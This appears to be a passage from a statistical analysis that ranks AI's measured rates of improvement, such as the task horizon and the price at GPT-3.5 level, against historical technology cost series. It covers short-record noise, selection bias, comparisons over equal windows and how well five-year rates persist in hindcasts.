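This weakens the case that the task horizon is an outlier. Its published interval lies entirely above DNA sequencing's rate of 0.84, but that comparison treats 0.84 as exact. DNA sequencing has a measured K of 0.83 over 12 yearly changes, so its rate has a standard error of 0.24. With a K of 0.7 for the horizon, the gap of 0.45 between the two rates is only about 1.3 times its standard error. If shocks last, the task horizon is probably improving faster than DNA sequencing did, but it does not pass the test for an outlier. The evidence that it belongs in the upper tail is stronger, because even the interval from the line starts above 0.475, the threshold for the highest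 tenth of the MIT domains.

The strength of the evidence that the horizon's growth has sped up also depends on K. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives rates of 2.30 for recent years and 1.10 for the years before 2024. With two recent years and five earlier ones, the difference between these rates is 1.4 standard errors if K is 1.0, and 2.0 if K is 0.7. A difference of 2.0 standard errors would be fairly good evidence of a speed-up if someone had chosen 2024 as the dividing line in advance.

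Price records are even shorter. For performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the logarithm of the lowest price fell by 3.28 in the first year and by 2.37 in the second. The standard deviation of these two changes is 0.64, far below the 2.2 that the line predicts, but a standard deviation calculated from two numbers is almost useless. With only two changes, the correct multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval for the average yearly fall runs from about −3 to 8.6.

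Noise in a short record makes AI's rank uncertain but does not by itself inflate it, because the record is as likely to understate a rate as to overstate it. The rank becomes biased when people choose series, or parts of series, because of how fast they improved.

### Selection in the historical data

Farmer and Lafond say they chose their series mainly by availability. Lafond and colleagues note that the database comes from experience curves in the literature and is not a representative sample of products. The MIT domains are not a random sample either. People record a technology's performance for decades only if they care about it, and they probably care more about technologies that visibly improve. If so, the datasets contain too many fast-improving technologies, which makes AI's rank too low.

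Requiring a long record may raise AI's rank because it excludes technologies that improved rapidly for a few years and were then replaced. Those would be the closest competitors for a young technology such as AI.

Dropping technologies without statistically significant improvement also lowers AI's rank slightly. Farmer and Lafond tested whether each series' average yearly change differed from zero and removed the 13 of 66 that failed at the 10 percent level. The result depends on how noisy a series is as well as how fast it improves. Brazilian ethanol failed with a k of 0.05 because its K was 0.22, while American milk passed with a k of 0.02 because its cost hardly fluctuated. Removing the 13 raises the median k from about 0.06 to 0.07. None of them is near the top, so each AI series still has the same number of technologies ahead of it but fewer behind it. AI chips, for instance, go from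 fifth of 67 to fifth of 54.

The MIT group's use of record-breaking points makes little difference to AI's rank when the AI series also tracks records, as the task horizon does. But comparing an AI price series that contains only record lows with the cost series, which include years when costs rose, can favor AI.

Some of the highest MIT rates are based on very few observations. MRI, in third place, has six points, and 3D printing, in fifth, has five. Under the random-walk model, the small number of points matters less for MRI because they span 26 years. The line gives MRI an interval of 0.33 to 0.62, which is narrower than the 0.38 to 0.92 for optical telecommunication, which has 13 points over only 14 years. With so few points, an error in one of them is a greater concern, since the first and last points largely determine the slope.

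The highest of many uncertain rates also tend to be overestimates, because random error is more likely to have raised them than lowered them. The test for an outlier compares AI with the single highest rate in a dataset, so this makes the test harder for AI to pass.

### Selection in the AI data

Researchers and journalists pay most attention to AI measures that improve fast. Suppose ten independent measures all have a true k of 1.0 and two years of data. At the noise the line predicts, each measured rate has a standard error of 0.55, and the fastest of the ten would show a k of about 1.85 on average. Actual AI measures depend on many of the same models, so selecting the fastest has a smaller effect, but it always raises AI's rank.

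Among Epoch AI's price declines, for instance, someone could quote the fastest, with a k of 6.80, instead of the median, 3.91.

Benchmark selection makes AI progress look faster and raises AI's rank. Benchmarks attract little interest when scores barely move, and researchers replace them when they stop being useful because models are close to a perfect score. The surviving record therefore covers mainly the period of rapid improvement in between. The historical data may have a similar bias. The MIT record for passenger aircraft ends in 1975 and the one for photolithography in 1986. If interest faded as progress slowed, the improvement rates calculated from these records are too high as well.

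Progress can also go unmeasured once models master a test. For example, a series that stops at METR's last reliable measurement leaves out any gains by the newest models. If growth has recently sped up, leaving out those gains lowers AI's measured rate of improvement and its rank.

The choice of start date can change a rate as much as the choice of measure. The task horizon's k is 1.29 measured from 2019 but 2.86 measured from 2024. A start date chosen after seeing the data could raise or lower a rate, but someone describing a recent acceleration will start from when it began. This raises AI's rank unless the older technologies are also measured from when their accelerations began.

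### Comparing equal windows

The best remedy is to compare periods of equal length. A rate from AI's fastest three years should be ranked against the fastest three years of other technologies, not their averages over decades.

The average and the noise of a series limit how fast its best years can have been. If a series has m yearly changes with average k and standard deviation K, then its rate over any n of those years is at most

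k + K × √[(m − 1)(m − n) / (m × n)]

A series reaches this ceiling only if its n fast years were all equally fast and the others all equally slow, so the true maximum is usually lower. The random-walk model gives a more typical value. The 12 yearly changes for DNA sequencing divide into four three-year blocks, and the highest of four random draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of a three-year rate is 0.83/√3 = 0.48, so the fastest block should have a k of about 0.84 + 1.03 × 0.48 = 1.33.

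The table gives both values for the five fastest cost series, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's averages and noise.

| Series | Full record | Fastest 3 years, expected | Ceiling | Fastest 5 years, expected | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.78 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
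| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The expected values are somewhat too low, because the fastest three years may straddle two of the separate blocks and because years of fast improvement tend to cluster. Even so, three of the four hardware series have an expected fastest three-year rate above 0.651, the highest full-record rate in the MIT set. AI chips, with a k of 0.40 over three years, would drop from fifth to sixth among the cost series, behind laser diodes.

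AI's fastest series can be compared with DNA sequencing in the same way:

| AI series | k | Window | DNA sequencing, ceiling for the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon since 2019 | 1.29 | 7 years | 1.51 |
| Task horizon since 2023 | 1.94 | 3 years | 2.22 |
| Task horizon since 2024 | 2.86 | 2 years | 2.62 |
| Price at GPT-3.5 level | 3.07 | About 2 years | 2.62 |

The first two AI rates are below the ceiling, so DNA sequencing may have improved as fast as the task horizon over a period of the same length. The averages and noise alone are not enough to tell whether it did, though the expected value of 1.33 for a three-year period suggests it did not.

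The last two AI rates are above DNA sequencing's two-year ceiling, the fastest rate it can have achieved between yearly figures two years apart. That ceiling is the highest of any cost series, and the next highest is DRAM's, at 1.99. AI therefore still ranks first in the shortest windows, but by less than the usual comparison suggests. The horizon's rate since 2024 is 3.4 times DNA sequencing's full-record average, about 1.8 times its expected fastest two-year rate (1.58), and 1.1 times its ceiling.

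### How well five-year rates last

A short run of fast improvement would matter more for a ranking if such runs usually continued. Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, in which they pretended to be at a past date, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. They estimated each rate from the five yearly changes up to that date and extended it for up to 20 years. Doing this from every possible starting year for the 53 improving technologies produced 6,391 forecasts.

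The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where the errors are squared and m is again the number of yearly changes behind the rate. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true rate. With m at 5, the two are equal for a forecast five years ahead. After that, the uncertainty of the original five-year rate matters more than anything that happens later.

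Farmer and Lafond's model matched the size of the actual errors only when it included a tendency for good years to follow good years. When it assumed independent shocks, it predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. With the tendency included, the difference between a five-year rate and the rate over the next five years has a standard deviation of about 0.81K. The table below combines this with the line for K to give ranges that should contain about two thirds of the later rates.

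| Rate over five years | Likely range over the next five |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02–0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.14–0.66 |
| 0.84 | 0.31–1.37 |
| 1.29 | 0.48–2.10 |

A five-year rate distinguishes a technology like DRAM from one like beer, but it is much less useful for ranking the fastest technologies, because their ranges overlap almost completely. The last row is again an extrapolation.

Longer records gave better forecasts. When Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes instead of 4, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's rate were constant. For AI, the trend since 2019 is therefore probably a better estimate of the long-run rate than the trend since 2024, unless the rate has permanently changed. Such changes do occur. Farmer and Lafond see several clear breaks in their series, and in Nordhaus's data the rate for computers tripled from one decade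 to the next.

Prediction intervals based on long records have been accurate in other tests. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for 2014 to 2018 were within the predicted range.

The evidence does not show that improvement rates generally decline over time. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but they found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies, whose costs mostly fell faster than both experts and data-based models had predicted.

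These tests include forecasts made after both slow and fast periods, but people tend to notice a technology after a fast one. The next few years are then likely to be slower, even if the underlying rate stays the same. In the model with independent shocks, the fastest three-year block for DNA sequencing has an expected k of 1.33, but the expected k for a new three-year period after the record ends is still 0.84.
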